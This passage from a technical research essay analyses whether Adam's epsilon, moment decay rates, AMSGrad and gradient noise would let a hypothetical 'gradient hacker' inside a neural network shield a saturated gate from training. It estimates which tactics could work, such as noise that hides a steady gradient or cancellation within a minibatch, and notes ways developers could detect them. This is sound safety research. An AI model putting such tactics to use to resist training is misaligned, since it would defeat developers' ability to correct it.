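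The experiments compared a baseline epsilon of 10⁻⁹ with three remedies: a constant epsilon of 10⁻¹⁵, an epsilon scaled separately for each type of layer to match the predicted gradients, and Adam-atan2, which removes epsilon altogether. All three improved the loss substantially for the mean-field parameterization and modestly for one other. They made no difference at any size tested for the standard parameterization or for muP, a rule designed to let developers reuse learning rates across widths.

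The result for the standard parameterization seems to conflict with an experiment by Wortsman and colleagues, who improved the loss of a 4.6-billion-parameter model by lowering epsilon from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻¹⁵. Everett and colleagues used a baseline epsilon already ten times lower than 10⁻⁸, which may account for some of the difference. They advise that 10⁻⁸ is probably acceptable for standard models with up to a billion parameters, and that larger models need a smaller constant epsilon or one that scales by layer.

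Adam-atan2 replaces the division m̂/(√v̂ + ε) with atan2(m̂, √v̂), which returns the arctangent of m̂/√v̂ and is defined even when both numbers are zero. The result is close to the ratio itself when the ratio is small and levels off at π/2 when it is very large. With a constant gradient the ratio is 1, so the plain form of Adam-atan2 takes a step of π/4 (about 0.79) times the learning rate, however small the gradient is. A gate at z = 30 would close in about 382,000 steps instead of a billion, as long as the computer can still represent the gradient. Of the methods compared here, Adam-atan2 most directly removes the protection that epsilon gives.

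Changing epsilon within its usual range often has little visible effect. Orvieto and Gower varied it in 160-million-parameter language models whose other settings were tuned for an epsilon of 10⁻⁸. Perplexity stayed between 21.56 and 21.91 for every value they tested from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹⁵, about as much variation as between random seeds. At 10⁻³ it rose to 23.34. They clipped the gradient's length to 1, so the typical entry was at most about 8 × 10⁻⁵, and an epsilon of 10⁻³ was at least 12 times larger.

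Even with epsilon at 10⁻³, Adam stayed far ahead of SGD with clipping. Some parameters probably had gradients large enough that epsilon barely affected their updates, although Orvieto and Gower did not test this explanation. Perplexity also measures the whole model, so one stuck gate would hardly change it. Lowering epsilon from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹⁵ raises the z at which the gate's gradient equals epsilon from 13.8 to 34.5, but perplexity barely changes. At this scale, developers could therefore lower epsilon and weaken the protection with almost no loss in performance.

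*Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a small test of models that combine attention with state-space layers, which carry information along a text in a running state. Over 2,000 training steps, varying epsilon between 10⁻¹⁰ and 10⁻⁶ changed the loss by less than 0.07 nats, the natural-logarithm unit of loss. Using 10⁻⁴ raised the loss by 0.10 nats in a model of width 256 and by 0.30 nats in one of width 1,024. The researchers attribute the damage to AdamW behaving more like SGD. The larger damage in the wider model is consistent with its gradients being smaller.

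These results are mostly compatible. Epsilon has little effect on the loss while it is well below typical gradients and harms training once it exceeds them, but this threshold falls as models grow. The exceptions come from differences in parameterization and learning rate, which change the size of the gradients.

### A caution about fixed gradients

The formula for a constant gradient assumes that changing epsilon does not change the gradients. Kyo (2026), in *Replaying the Same Gradients at a Different ε*, tested that assumption on the output weights for a rare token that occurred four times in the training text. During a run with an epsilon of 10⁻⁸, Kyo calculated how far these weights would have moved if Adam had processed the same gradients with a larger epsilon. Kyo then repeated the training with the larger epsilon and compared how far the weights actually moved with the calculated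 distance.

In the three main runs, with epsilon at 10⁻⁴, the weights moved 8.9 to 11.4 times as far as the calculation predicted. With epsilon at 10⁻⁵, they moved roughly 3 to 4 times as far, which was just inside the tolerance Kyo had fixed in advance. In separate runs, raising epsilon for these weights alone reproduced the change in their movement. Raising it for all the other parameters also produced part of the change.

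A plausible reason is that weights that have moved less still have more to correct, so they keep receiving larger gradients. The gate calculation already includes this effect for z by recomputing the gradient as z falls. It leaves out how the rest of the network responds, which could speed up or slow down the gate. Kyo's experiment covers one row of weights in one small family of models, so its factor of about ten does not carry over to a saturated gate. But it shows that calculations assuming fixed gradients can greatly overstate how much epsilon slows a parameter's movement.

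### Epsilon in practice

Epsilon defaults to 10⁻⁸ in the PyTorch library and 10⁻⁷ in the Keras library. Meta used 10⁻⁵ for its language model Llama 2, according to Su's post on kexue.fm. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Allen Institute for AI lowered epsilon from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁸ for its open OLMo 2 language models, which allowed larger updates early in training. Epsilon has therefore varied by a factor of a thousand between serious training runs, though these examples do not establish what most developers do.

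The difference is large enough to determine whether a gate stays open. Walsh and colleagues pretrained the 7-billion-parameter model for roughly 930,000 steps, using 3.9 trillion tokens in batches of about 4.2 million. The next table shows how high z must start for the gate to stay open through that many steps, with Adam's learning rate fixed at 0.0001 and no weight decay. The middle column uses the original gate. The last column uses a loss multiplied by 3 × 10⁻⁶, so that the gradient before saturation matches the typical gradient entry in a clipped model with 100 billion parameters.

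| Epsilon | Starting z, original gate | Starting z, gate with an ordinary gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | 15.9 | 3.1 |
| 10⁻⁸ | 22.7 | 10.2 |
| 10⁻¹⁵ | 38.5 | 26.1 |

With epsilon at 10⁻⁵, a gate in the last column stays open at z = 3.1, where a sigmoid is only moderately saturated. But the ordinary parameters then move slowly, at about a quarter of the learning rate per step. With epsilon at 10⁻⁸, the ordinary parameters move at nearly full speed while a gate at z = 10.2 stays open, which would suit a gradient hacker better.

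These figures are for a logit that is itself a single parameter. A logit computed from 768 weights can fall about 768 times as fast, which raises the starting z needed at ε = 10⁻⁸ from 10.2 to about 17.

Developers also limit saturation because it can make training diverge. Wortsman and colleagues reproduced a known failure in which attention scores grow until each position attends almost entirely to one other position, which is the kind of saturation a gradient hacker could use. A common remedy is to normalize the vectors that produce the scores, as Walsh and colleagues did in OLMo 2 to keep the scores from growing too large. This normalization would also make it harder to protect an attention weight by widening the gap between scores.

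A larger epsilon can help in later stages of training. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) describes sudden collapses during direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better of two answers. Raising epsilon reduced the collapses. The paper suggests that a very small epsilon makes Adam take steps of nearly constant size even when the loss is flat and the gradient is close to zero, which makes the updates noisy. The same property that lets Adam move a saturated gate may thus destabilize this kind of training. The larger epsilon slowed learning, and the paper notes that a higher learning rate can compensate. Where epsilon dominates, the speed at which Adam would close the gate depends on η/ε, so a higher learning rate also restores part of that speed.

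## Can Adam's memory of past gradients delay it?

When a gradient suddenly becomes tiny, Adam can take thousands of steps to adjust, because v, its running average of squared gradients, still reflects the earlier, larger ones. This delay grows only with the logarithm of the factor by which the gradient shrinks, so it usually ends well within a long training run. Adam's memory can also weaken protection, since a single small gradient after a long run of much smaller ones moves a parameter much further than usual. The figures below are calculated from the update rule, with epsilon set to zero unless stated. Experiments on sudden jumps in training loss give evidence that v decays in real networks as these calculations assume.

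### A sudden fall in the gradient

Suppose a parameter's gradient has had a constant size G for a long time and then drops to G/R, perhaps because a gate has suddenly saturated. Before the drop, v equals G². Each later step multiplies this old contribution by β₂, so after t steps

v = G²·β₂ᵗ + (G/R)²·(1 − β₂ᵗ)

The average gradient m adjusts much faster. With β₁ = 0.9 and a millionfold fall, the new gradient makes up half of m after about 130 steps. Adam is then dividing the new gradient by something close to the old size, so the step is about a millionth of a learning rate. It doubles roughly every 1,400 steps as v decays. The old and new contributions to v are equal, and Adam is back to about 70% of a full step, when

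t = 2·ln R / (−ln β₂) ≈ 2·ln R / (1 − β₂)

If gradients shrink by a factor of R = 10⁶, the delay from Adam's memory of past gradients lasts about 27,600 steps at β₂ = 0.999 and about 540 steps at β₂ = 0.95. At 0.999, each further tenfold fall in the gradients adds about 4,600 steps.

In the gate example, suppose z jumps from 0, where the gradient is 0.25, to 15, where it is 0.0000003. With β₂ = 0.999 and a learning rate of 0.0001, the lag from Adam's memory of larger gradients adds about 26,000 steps to the 150,000 that Adam needs to close the gate, or 17%. The lag matters far more when Adam would otherwise close the gate quickly. If 768 weights with steady inputs of size 1 feed the gate, Adam would close it from z = 15 in about 200 steps without the lag, but needs about 17,000 with it.

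### A fresh optimizer

Adam stores m and v separately from the network's weights. If a developer starts fine-tuning with a new optimizer, both values start at zero, so the first step is again one full learning rate. A gate that was 27,600 steps away from full-sized updates gets one immediately. The delay remains if the developer continues training with the saved m and v.

Fine-tuning may still be too short to close the gate. With a learning rate of 0.00001, a thousand steps move a single-parameter logit by only about 0.01, but they would move a logit with 768 steady inputs by about 7.7. Developers also often raise the learning rate gradually from near zero, which makes the first steps small for every parameter.

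### A gradient that becomes exactly zero

If the gradient drops to exactly zero instead of to a small value, momentum keeps the parameter moving for a short time. At each step m shrinks by 10% and √v by only 0.05%, so the next updates are about 0.90, 0.81 and 0.73 learning rates, and so on. They add up to about 9 learning rates in the old direction. After that, only weight decay, if used, can move the parameter. The decay of v can't restore the step size, because there is no gradient left to rescale.

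The same carry-over happens when the gradient becomes tiny. If the gradient shrinks a millionfold and reverses direction, momentum keeps pushing the parameter in the old direction for about 130 steps, but the parameter again moves only about 9 learning rates in total.

### A rare gradient after a long silence

With the default settings, a single gradient after a long silence moves a parameter about 32 learning rates in total, starting with a step of about 3.2. Kingma and Ba give the size of that first step as the upper limit in "the most severe case of sparsity", where every earlier gradient was zero. For any decay rates with β₁ below √β₂, the total is

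(1 − β₁)/√(1 − β₂) · 1/(1 − β₁/√β₂)

learning rates.

After one isolated gradient g, √v is only about 3% of |g|, so an epsilon of 10⁻⁸ halves the first step when g is 3 × 10⁻⁷, compared with 10⁻⁸ for a steady gradient. In the gate example, this happens at z = 15 instead of 18.4. A large first step also requires a long run of near-zero gradients beforehand. If the earlier gradients were as large as the new one, v takes about 6,900 steps at β₂ = 0.999 to fall to a thousandth of its old value, and the first step after that is still only 2.2 learning rates.

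Several gradients in a row can produce larger steps. The appendix of *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) derives an upper bound of 10 learning rates per step for these settings. The true maximum is about 7.3, which Adam reaches when the gradient grows by about 11% at every step. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) proves that, in a simplified one-parameter model, the average size of Adam's update stays bounded however rare the gradients are, provided β₁² is less than β₂. If β₁² were greater, √v would shrink faster than m between gradients, and the steps would grow.

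When a gate rarely lets a gradient through, its parameters get a large update each time but still move slowly on average. If a gradient arrives in a fraction p of steps, and p is well below one in a thousand, the parameters move about 32p learning rates per step on average. At one step in 10,000, that is 0.3% of Adam's usual speed. Adam compensates less for rare gradients once the gaps between them are longer than the memory in v.

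The table shows how the decay rates change these results.

| β₁ | β₂ | Steps to recover from a millionfold fall | Learning rates moved after the gradient becomes zero | Learning rates moved after one isolated gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.999 | 27,600 | 9 | 32 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 2,750 | 9.5 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 540 | 12 | 6 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 540 | 38 | 9 |

Lowering β₂ shortens the delay. *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports that many recent language-model projects use 0.95 or lower. In those projects, a sudden fall in its gradient would protect a parameter for hundreds of steps, not tens of thousands.

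### AMSGrad makes the delay permanent

Adam's delay ends because v decays. *On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond* (Reddi, Kale and Kumar, 2019) proposed AMSGrad, which divides by the square root of the largest v so far instead of the current one. After the gradient falls from G to G/R, AMSGrad's steps stay at 1/R of the learning rate for as long as the gradient stays that small, as in SGD with a learning rate of η/G. If the gate's z jumps from 0 to 15 as before, AMSGrad needs about 8 billion steps to close it, compared with about 176,000 for Adam. Even one early gradient of size G raises √v to about 3% of G at β₂ = 0.999, and AMSGrad never divides by less than that afterwards.

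Reddi and colleagues made the change because Adam can end up at the worst possible answer, even on a simple problem. In their example, a parameter x lies between −1 and 1. The loss is C·x at every third step, with C greater than 2, and −x at the other two. Over three steps the gradients add up to C − 2, which is positive, so the best choice is x = −1. With β₁ at zero and a very small β₂, Adam shrinks the large gradient by a factor of almost C, so the two gradients of −1 outweigh it and x moves to +1. They proved that a similar problem exists for any fixed β₁ and β₂ with β₁ below √β₂, and that adding an epsilon does not remove the difficulty. *On the Convergence of Adam, Revisited* (2026) analyses the same kind of pattern, with gradients of slightly more than 2, then −1, then −1, and notes that AMSGrad's maximum removes the repeating rise and fall of v that causes the failure.

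The property that gives AMSGrad its better guarantees would therefore also preserve a saturated gate. *AdaX* (2020) treats AMSGrad's response to shrinking gradients as a partial advantage, because a floor under v lets the steps shrink along with the gradients. It adds that the benefit depends on when v reaches its maximum, since AMSGrad behaves exactly like Adam while v is still rising. AMSGrad would thus give extra protection only to a gate that had large gradients before tiny ones, not to one that was saturated from the start of training.

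### Evidence from the slingshot effect

If v decays after gradients shrink, Adam's steps should stay large even when the loss is very low. In *The Slingshot Mechanism*, Thilak, Littwin and colleagues (2022) found this kind of behaviour late in training. They trained a two-layer transformer with about 450,000 parameters on division modulo a prime, a task with a limited set of questions and exact answers. They used Adam with a learning rate of 0.001, β₂ = 0.98, epsilon of 10⁻⁸ and no weight decay.

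The network fitted its training examples within about 300 steps. Long after that, the weights of its last layer went through cycles in which they grew rapidly while the loss stayed low, then stopped growing when the loss jumped. Thilak and colleagues call this the slingshot effect, because the optimizer seems to fling the weights into a different region. They found it with Adam, AdamW and RMSprop on several architectures and datasets, including a vision transformer trained on 1,000 images, which went through five clear cycles. They did not find it with SGD, with or without momentum, or with Adagrad, which divides by the root of the sum of all past squared gradients. That sum never shrinks, so Adagrad's steps cannot grow back, which fits the explanation that a shrinking v is responsible.

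Smaller values of epsilon produced more cycles, and raising epsilon to 10⁻⁵ eliminated them. The network trained with 10⁻⁵ had not learned to answer questions outside its training set after 500,000 steps, whereas networks with slingshots usually did learn to. Weight decay also made training stable, as did normalizing the last layer's weights and inputs, and with these methods the network still generalized. Thilak and colleagues suggested that the optimizer amplifies directions with small gradients until it becomes unstable, but said that they had no satisfactory theoretical explanation.

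A later post, *the slingshot helps with learning*, studies a simpler case. A network with one hidden layer learns to compute whether an odd number of three particular bits in a 40-bit input are 1. The loss, and therefore the gradient, is exactly zero once the network classifies every example by a wide enough margin. While the gradient is zero, m fades quickly and v fades more slowly. Meanwhile, AdamW's weight decay keeps shrinking the weights until an example falls inside the margin again. This produces the first nonzero gradient in a long time, and AdamW responds with a step about 3.2 times the learning rate, which matches the calculation for a rare gradient.

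In the post's experiments, resetting AdamW's memory of past gradients (m and v) just before a slingshot made the jump in the loss substantially smaller but did not remove it, and the reset had to be repeated during the run. This is fairly direct evidence that the optimizer's old state causes much of the jump. The post did not find slingshots without AdamW's form of weight decay, which conflicts with the results of Thilak and colleagues, and its author suggests that several different instabilities may look alike. The explanation is also incomplete for the usual language-model loss, which never reaches zero.

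### Evidence from loss spikes

Bai and colleagues studied sudden spikes in the loss under Adam and measured the decay of v directly. They first minimized θ²/2, where plain gradient descent converges for any learning rate below 2. Adam's loss fell steadily and then jumped, even at a learning rate of 0.001.

A growing effective learning rate, η/√v, causes the spikes. As θ approaches zero, its gradient shrinks and v decays, so η/√v rises. The spikes began when it reached about 38. *Adaptive Gradient Methods at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2022) had derived the same threshold for Adam with β₁ = 0.9: 38 divided by the curvature, which is 1 in this problem. Above that threshold, each step overshoots the minimum by more than the last.

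Overshooting makes the gradient grow, which should raise v and correct the problem, but v responds too late. Bai and colleagues report a run with β₂ = 0.99 in which the gradient had fallen to about 10⁻¹⁵ while √v was still about 0.1. Training became unstable at step 782. The gradient then grew, but v kept falling by a fixed factor each step because the new gradients were still too small to affect it. The loss began to recover only at step 845. With β₂ = 0.9, v followed the gradient closely, and the loss rose only slightly before settling into small oscillations.

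The pattern also appeared in transformers. A model with about 10 million parameters, trained with β₂ = 0.999 on synthetic reasoning data, had seven spikes. Before each one, v for the token embeddings and some of the attention weights was multiplied by about 0.999003 per step, almost exactly β₂. Retraining with β₂ = 0.9 reduced the spikes. Lowering β₂ also made spikes less frequent in a 187-million-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens of text. In a small two-layer network, raising epsilon to 0.1 when a spike began removed it.

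The measured decay rate supports the calculation of the delay, because Adam's steps recover at that rate after a sudden fall in the gradient. But the measurements cover whole blocks of parameters, and nobody appears to have measured how long a single saturated unit takes to regain full-sized steps. Spikes are unlikely to start at the gate, because the curvature on its flat part is negative and about as small as the gradient, so dividing by √v does not create the overshooting that Bai and colleagues describe. A spike elsewhere in the network could still change the gate's inputs and end the saturation.

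### Does setting β₁ equal to β₂ help?

Fernández-Hernández, Pérez-Corral and colleagues (2026), in *Why Adam Works Better with β1 = β2*, prove that Adam is scale invariant to first order only when β₁ and β₂ are equal. They consider a change of scale in the current gradient alone, while m and v keep their values. The result is compatible with the scale invariance that Kingma and Ba describe, which concerns a change of scale in every gradient, past and present. A change in the current gradient alone is closer to what happens when a unit saturates during training.

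They treat Adam as a continuous process and find that, when the gradient changes slowly, the step in learning rates is approximately

sign(g)·[1 + (τ₂ − τ₁)·δ]

Here δ is the relative change in the gradient's size per step, and τ₁ and τ₂ are the memory lengths of m and v, about 1/(1 − β₁) and 1/(1 − β₂) steps. With the default settings, τ₁ is 10 and τ₂ is 1,000. If the gradient shrinks by 0.01% per step, Adam's steps are about 10% shorter than a full learning rate. When β₁ equals β₂, the correction vanishes, leaving only smaller terms.

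Experiments tested the idea on six combinations of network and dataset, with β₁ and β₂ each set to 0.9, 0.99 or 0.999, and measured how much the overall size of the update fluctuated. In four of the six, setting β₂ equal to β₁ always gave the smoothest updates for a given β₁. In the other two, it did so in 78% and 75% of comparisons. For a small language model trained on Wikipedia text with β₁ = 0.9, the fluctuation was 0.63 with β₂ = 0.9 and 1.15 with β₂ = 0.999. These figures describe the update as a whole and do not isolate parameters whose gradients had shrunk.

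The theorem assumes slow change, so it does not cover a gate that saturates suddenly. With β₂ = 0.999, √v can shrink by at most 0.05% per step. If the gradient shrinks faster than that, Adam's steps get smaller for as long as the shrinking continues, and then take time to recover. After a sudden millionfold fall in the gradient, setting both β₁ and β₂ to 0.95 still leaves a delay of about 540 steps. The steps drop to about 1/500 of the learning rate instead of about a millionth, because m also keeps some of the old gradient. But during the first half of the delay, the old gradient still determines most of the step's direction.

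### Can a gradient hacker bargain with Adam?

Millidge's *Gradient hacking is extremely difficult* gives several reasons why gradient descent is hard to manipulate. One is that it is stateless, meaning each update depends only on the current gradient. A gradient hacker therefore cannot raise the loss now in exchange for lowering it later, and gets no credit for having lowered it before. This is true of plain SGD, but Adam's updates also depend on past gradients, so the argument does not carry over to Adam unchanged.

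Under Adam, large past gradients make a parameter's next steps smaller, and the example by Reddi and colleagues shows that some sequences of gradients can even move a parameter the wrong way. A gradient hacker could exploit this if it could choose when its parameters received large and small gradients. In ordinary pretraining, however, the network does not choose the order of its training examples, and nobody has shown that a network can produce such a sequence on purpose.

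A gradient hacker couldn't bargain using Adam's memory alone, because Adam stores averages of gradients and their squares but keeps no record of the loss. It therefore can't reward a gradient hacker for having lowered the loss earlier or for promising to lower it later. The average of squared gradients, v, can shrink a step but cannot reverse it. The average of gradients, m, can keep a parameter moving in an outdated direction only briefly. With β₁ = 0.9, m changes sign about seven steps after a steady gradient reverses without changing size.

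The delay from v is also hard to extend. At β₂ = 0.999, a single drop in the gradient could hold Adam back for a million steps only if the gradient shrank by a factor of about 10²¹⁷, which is far beyond the range of the number formats used in training. A gradient hacker would instead have to renew the delay with further large gradients. These would also move the parameter unless they pointed in opposite directions and cancelled out.

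## Does gradient noise protect what smallness does not?

Gradient noise slows Adam in a way that small gradients do not. If a parameter's gradient fluctuates between minibatches by 100 times its average, Adam moves the parameter in the right direction at about one hundredth of its usual speed. Saturation alone rarely gives this protection, because it tends to shrink the average and the fluctuations together. A circuit could in principle mask a steady gradient by generating fluctuations, but these would have to cancel over time.

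### The average step

Suppose a parameter's gradient has an average μ over all minibatches and a spread (standard deviation) σ around it. The fluctuations largely average out of m, which settles around μ. They do not average out of v, because a squared gradient is positive whichever way the gradient fluctuates. The average squared gradient is μ² + σ², and Patitucci and Mokhtari (2026), in *Adaptive Optimization via Momentum on Variance-Normalized Gradients*, criticize Adam for mixing signal and noise in this way. Adam's average step is therefore about

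η·μ / √(μ² + σ²)

*MoLS* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula, which assumes that epsilon is negligible, that μ and σ change slowly, and that v stays close to its average.

The size of the step is η·r/√(1 + r²), so it depends on the gradient only through the signal-to-noise ratio r = |μ|/σ. Shrinking μ and σ by the same factor leaves the step unchanged, but shrinking μ alone shortens it. When r is well below 1, the average step is about ηr. Kingma and Ba considered these shorter steps desirable because a low ratio means more uncertainty about the true direction. They also noted that the ratio usually falls near an optimum, which shortens the steps automatically.

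With a ratio r of 0.01 and a learning rate of 0.0001, each step moves the parameter 0.000001 in the right direction on average, and about 0.0001 at random. Momentum spreads each random push over several steps without changing its total. The random pushes partly cancel, so over N steps they add up to about 0.0001·√N. After 10,000 steps, the directed and random movements are each about 0.01. After a million steps, they are about 1 and 0.1. In general, the directed movement matches the random movement after about 1/r² steps.

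The table applies this to the gate example, with noise added so that the ratio stays fixed as z falls.

| Signal-to-noise ratio | Average step, in learning rates | Steps until directed movement matches wandering | Adam steps from z = 20 to 0 (η = 0.0001) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 1 | 283,000 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 100 | 2 million |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 10,000 | 20 million |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 1 million | 200 million |

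Noise doesn't change SGD's average step, which is η·μ. SGD with a learning rate of 0.1 needs roughly 220,000 steps from z = 10, while Adam at a ratio of 0.01 needs 10 million. So noise can make Adam slower than SGD on a moderately saturated gate. A gate at z = 20 would stay open through a run as long as OLMo 2's 930,000 steps if its ratio stayed below about 0.2.

But noise also moves parameters. If 768 weights with steady inputs of size 1 feed the gate, the same noise drives all of them, so their random steps add up in z. Even with no signal, z would wander by about 20 in 68,000 steps, with either direction equally likely. A gradient hacker therefore could not rely on noise to keep such a gate in place.

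### Adam as a damped sign

In *Dissecting Adam*, Balles and Hennig (2017) describe Adam's update as the sign of m multiplied by a damping factor, 1/√(1 + σ²/μ²), which shortens the step when the sign is unreliable. Adam in effect estimates the relative variance, σ²/μ², as (v − m²)/m². Orvieto and Gower's later formula is an exact version of this for equal decay rates.

Balles and Hennig also worked out how much shortening is best. If minibatch gradients follow a normal distribution, the sign is right with probability ½ + ½·erf(r/√2), where erf is the error function. At a ratio r of 0.01, that is 50.4%, barely better than chance. Multiplying the noisy sign by twice this probability minus one brings it closest, on average, to the true sign. That factor is 0.008, close to Adam's 0.01, so Adam's slowness here is close to a sensible response to noisy gradients.

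Individual steps are longer than 0.01 learning rates because m is itself noisy. Balles and Hennig show that m keeps a share (1 − β₁)/(1 + β₁) of the noise's variance, or about 5% at β₁ = 0.9. Steps from pure noise therefore have a root mean square size of about 0.23 learning rates. The parameter makes slow progress because nearly half of these steps go the wrong way.

One study tested Adam's sign and damping separately to see which matters more, using three image tasks and a small model that predicted the text of *War and Peace* character by character. On the image tasks, the methods that used the sign behaved similarly with or without damping. On the text, the methods without the sign did better. Damping never hurt and often helped. *The Geometry of Sign Gradient Descent* (2020) reports that Adam performed about as well when the damping factors were shuffled at random among the parameters.

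Damping seems to matter more in Orvieto and Gower's language-model experiments, where carefully tuned sign descent with momentum still performed worse than Adam. Adding a fixed constant to sign descent's denominator shortens the step when m is small but ignores the noise, and it brought little or no improvement. All these experiments measure overall performance, so they don't show how fast one noisy parameter moves.

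### Why noise can slow Adam without explaining its advantage

Kunstner and colleagues found that noise does not explain why Adam beats SGD on language tasks, because the gap grew when they removed the noise. We would expect this from the formula for the average step, since removing noise should speed up Adam without changing SGD's average step.

Their loss curves fit this account. SGD followed a similar path at every batch size, whereas Adam reached the same error in fewer steps as the batches grew. The average gradient over B independent examples has a spread √B times smaller than a single example's gradient. Each stage of their experiments roughly quadrupled the batch, which would double the ratio of the mean gradient to its spread.

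With the same amount of data and the same learning rate, quadrupling the batch size makes a parameter whose gradient is mostly noise move half as far in total. Each step moves it about twice as far, but there are only a quarter as many steps. The developer can offset this by raising the learning rate.

### How noisy are real gradients?

*AdaMuon* (2025) reports that the measured root mean square of Adam's update is about 0.2 times the learning rate. At β₁ = 0.9, pure noise would give 0.23, and a mean-to-noise ratio of 0.2 at every parameter would give about 0.30. Noise therefore probably dominates the gradients of most parameters in ordinary training, although a minority could still have steady gradients, since the measurement is an average.

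Wen and colleagues measured the ratio in language models by holding the parameters fixed and comparing the gradients from 32 minibatches of 512 examples each. The attention matrices that produce and combine the values passed between positions generally had relatively high ratios, while the embeddings and the output layer often had low ones. *When Can You Get Away with Low Memory Adam?* (2025) found that the ratio followed similar trajectories on two collections of web text and in two sizes of GPT model.

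Wen and colleagues then raised the learning rate for groups of parameters with low ratios, which lowered perplexity. They used five groups for the whole network, so the method would not single out one slow gate. Measuring a single gate would also take far more data, because 32 minibatches cannot distinguish a ratio of 0.01 from zero. That takes upwards of 10,000 minibatches, for the same reason that Adam needs that many steps to make visible progress.

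Hernandez Moreno and Cagnetta (2026), in *Grammar Sparsity Sets How Transformers Learn Random Languages*, tested how the ratio of average gradient to noise affects training time. Before training small transformers with Adam on artificial languages with V symbols, they worked out a simplified linear model. In a language with few rules per symbol, each weight receives a gradient from only about 1/V of the samples. That divides the average gradient by V but the noise by only √V, so the ratio falls by a factor of √V and Adam needs about √V times as long. They calculate that SGD would need V times as long.

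In the transformers, the time to complete half of the fall in loss grew as V to the power 0.44 ± 0.03. For languages with many rules, the linear model predicts a power of 1, and the first stage of learning gave 1.00. That exponent depended on the definition of training time, however, and reached 1.45 when the threshold was 90% of the fall in loss instead of half. The experiments support the formula in a setting where rarity lowers the ratio, but they did not track individual parameters.

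### Does saturation lower the ratio?

If saturation shrinks the gradient by the same factor for every input, as it does when the gate's logit is a single bias, the ratio of the gradient's mean to its noise doesn't change. Adam then moves the gate as fast as before until the gradients are so small that epsilon limits the step size. Noise enlarges v, so the gradients must shrink further before that happens. Li and colleagues estimated a typical gradient spread of about 10⁻³ for an image network on a small dataset, a hundred times their figure for GPT-2. Saturation would have to shrink the image network's gradients by a factor of about 100,000 to reach an epsilon of 10⁻⁸.

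If a gate's logit depends on the input, the factor that shrinks its gradient varies between examples. Suppose the gate is fully saturated on 9,999 examples out of 10,000 and passes a normal gradient, always in the same direction, on the other one. With 256 examples per minibatch, about one batch in 40 contains such an example. The ratio of the gradient's mean to its standard deviation is then about 0.16, so Adam moves the gate at about 16% of its usual speed, while SGD moves it at 0.01%. With a million examples per batch, each batch contains about 100 such examples, the ratio is 10, and the protection under Adam is gone. Sparse gradients, which also interact with Adam's memory of past gradients, therefore protect the gate far less under Adam than under SGD.

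Milder variation protects the gate even less. If z varies between examples with a spread of 2 around an average of 20, the ratio is about 0.14 for one example and about 2.2 for 256 independent examples. At 2.2, Adam moves the gate at 91% of full speed. These figures assume the gradients would otherwise be identical, so noise from the rest of the network would lower the ratio.

Weights with a second use offer more promising protection. As in the earlier example of a shared weight, the second use can produce a gradient much larger than the gate's, but that gradient also moves the weight. If training has already fitted the second use, its gradient averages zero and no longer pushes the weight in a consistent direction, though it still fluctuates. If it fluctuates by 10⁻⁵ and the gate contributes a steady 10⁻⁹, Adam closes the gate at one ten-thousandth of its usual speed. The second use also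 keeps the weight from wandering too far, because the loss rises when it does. For this to work, every weight that feeds the gate would need such a second use.

### Hiding a steady gradient under fluctuations

A gradient hacker might try to inflate v on purpose. Suppose a parameter has a steady gradient μ, and on 1% of steps the hacker adds a fluctuation 1,000 times larger, positive or negative with equal chance. The average gradient is still μ, but the average squared gradient is now about 10,000·μ². Adam divides by about 100·μ instead of μ, so it moves the parameter about 100 times more slowly.

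Large fluctuations do occur in practice. *SPAM* (2025) describes sudden gradient spikes in language-model training and reports that one spike affects m for about 50 steps and v for more than 200. The decay rate of v also matters for the hiding circuit, since the 100-fold slowdown is for β₂ = 0.999. At β₂ = 0.95, a fluctuation's effect on v fades much sooner, and the slowdown is only about sixfold if the fluctuations come at random times.

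The main objection is that the noise protects the parameter only if its fluctuations cancel. In this example, they would contribute ten times as much as the steady gradient if they all pointed the same way. If more than 55% point the same way, their average exceeds the steady gradient they are supposed to hide, and Adam follows that average. The sign of each fluctuation depends on whether raising the parameter would have helped or hurt on the examples that produced it, and therefore on the correct answers, which the network has not seen when it computes its output.

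Unpredictable text might produce gradients with balanced signs without any planning. If a model's probabilities are right on average, a small change to them helps on some examples and hurts on others, and the effects cancel on average. A circuit could then make the parameter it protects strongly affect predictions on such examples, which would give that parameter large gradients of both signs. But the circuit would have to keep the balance while training changed the rest of the network, and the large gradients would also reach its other parameters. Nobody appears to have built such a circuit.

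### Cancellation within a minibatch

Fluctuations can also cancel before they reach Adam, because training averages gradients over each minibatch. Millidge lists this among the weaknesses of gradient descent in practice. A gradient hacker could raise the loss on some examples and lower it on others, so that the updates to its core parts average out. Millidge considers this difficult to detect, but thinks developers could spot the other weaknesses on his list, such as flat regions and gradient clipping, without understanding the network's inner workings in detail.

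Adam weakens the protection that imperfect cancellation provides. Suppose each of 256 examples independently contributes a gradient of +1 or −1, with two more positives than negatives on average. The average gradient is 2/256, or about 0.008, so SGD's average step is 128 times smaller than if every example contributed +1. Adam divides by the typical size of the minibatch gradient, which noise raises to about 0.063, so its average step is about an eighth of the learning rate. A larger batch would reduce the noise and bring that step closer to the full learning rate.

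A transformer also normally processes each sequence separately, so a gradient hacker could not see the rest of the batch and balance against it. It would have to make its effects cancel over the whole training set, and any steady imbalance would give Adam a direction to follow. Developers could look for such a circuit by comparing the gradients of individual examples, which ordinary training averages before the optimizer uses them.

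## Would a gradient hacker need gradients of exactly zero?

Under Adam, a gradient hacker would need gradients that are exactly zero, or far below epsilon, on nearly every training example. Adam can enlarge a tiny gradient but not a zero one. In real networks, units that never switch on produce exact zeros, and so does rounding in low-precision arithmetic. The gradient would not change the weights of a circuit behind such a zero, but training could still change the weights applied to its output.

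### What Adam does with a zero

If a parameter's gradient has been zero at every step, m and v are both zero, and the step is

η · 0 / (√0 + ε) = 0

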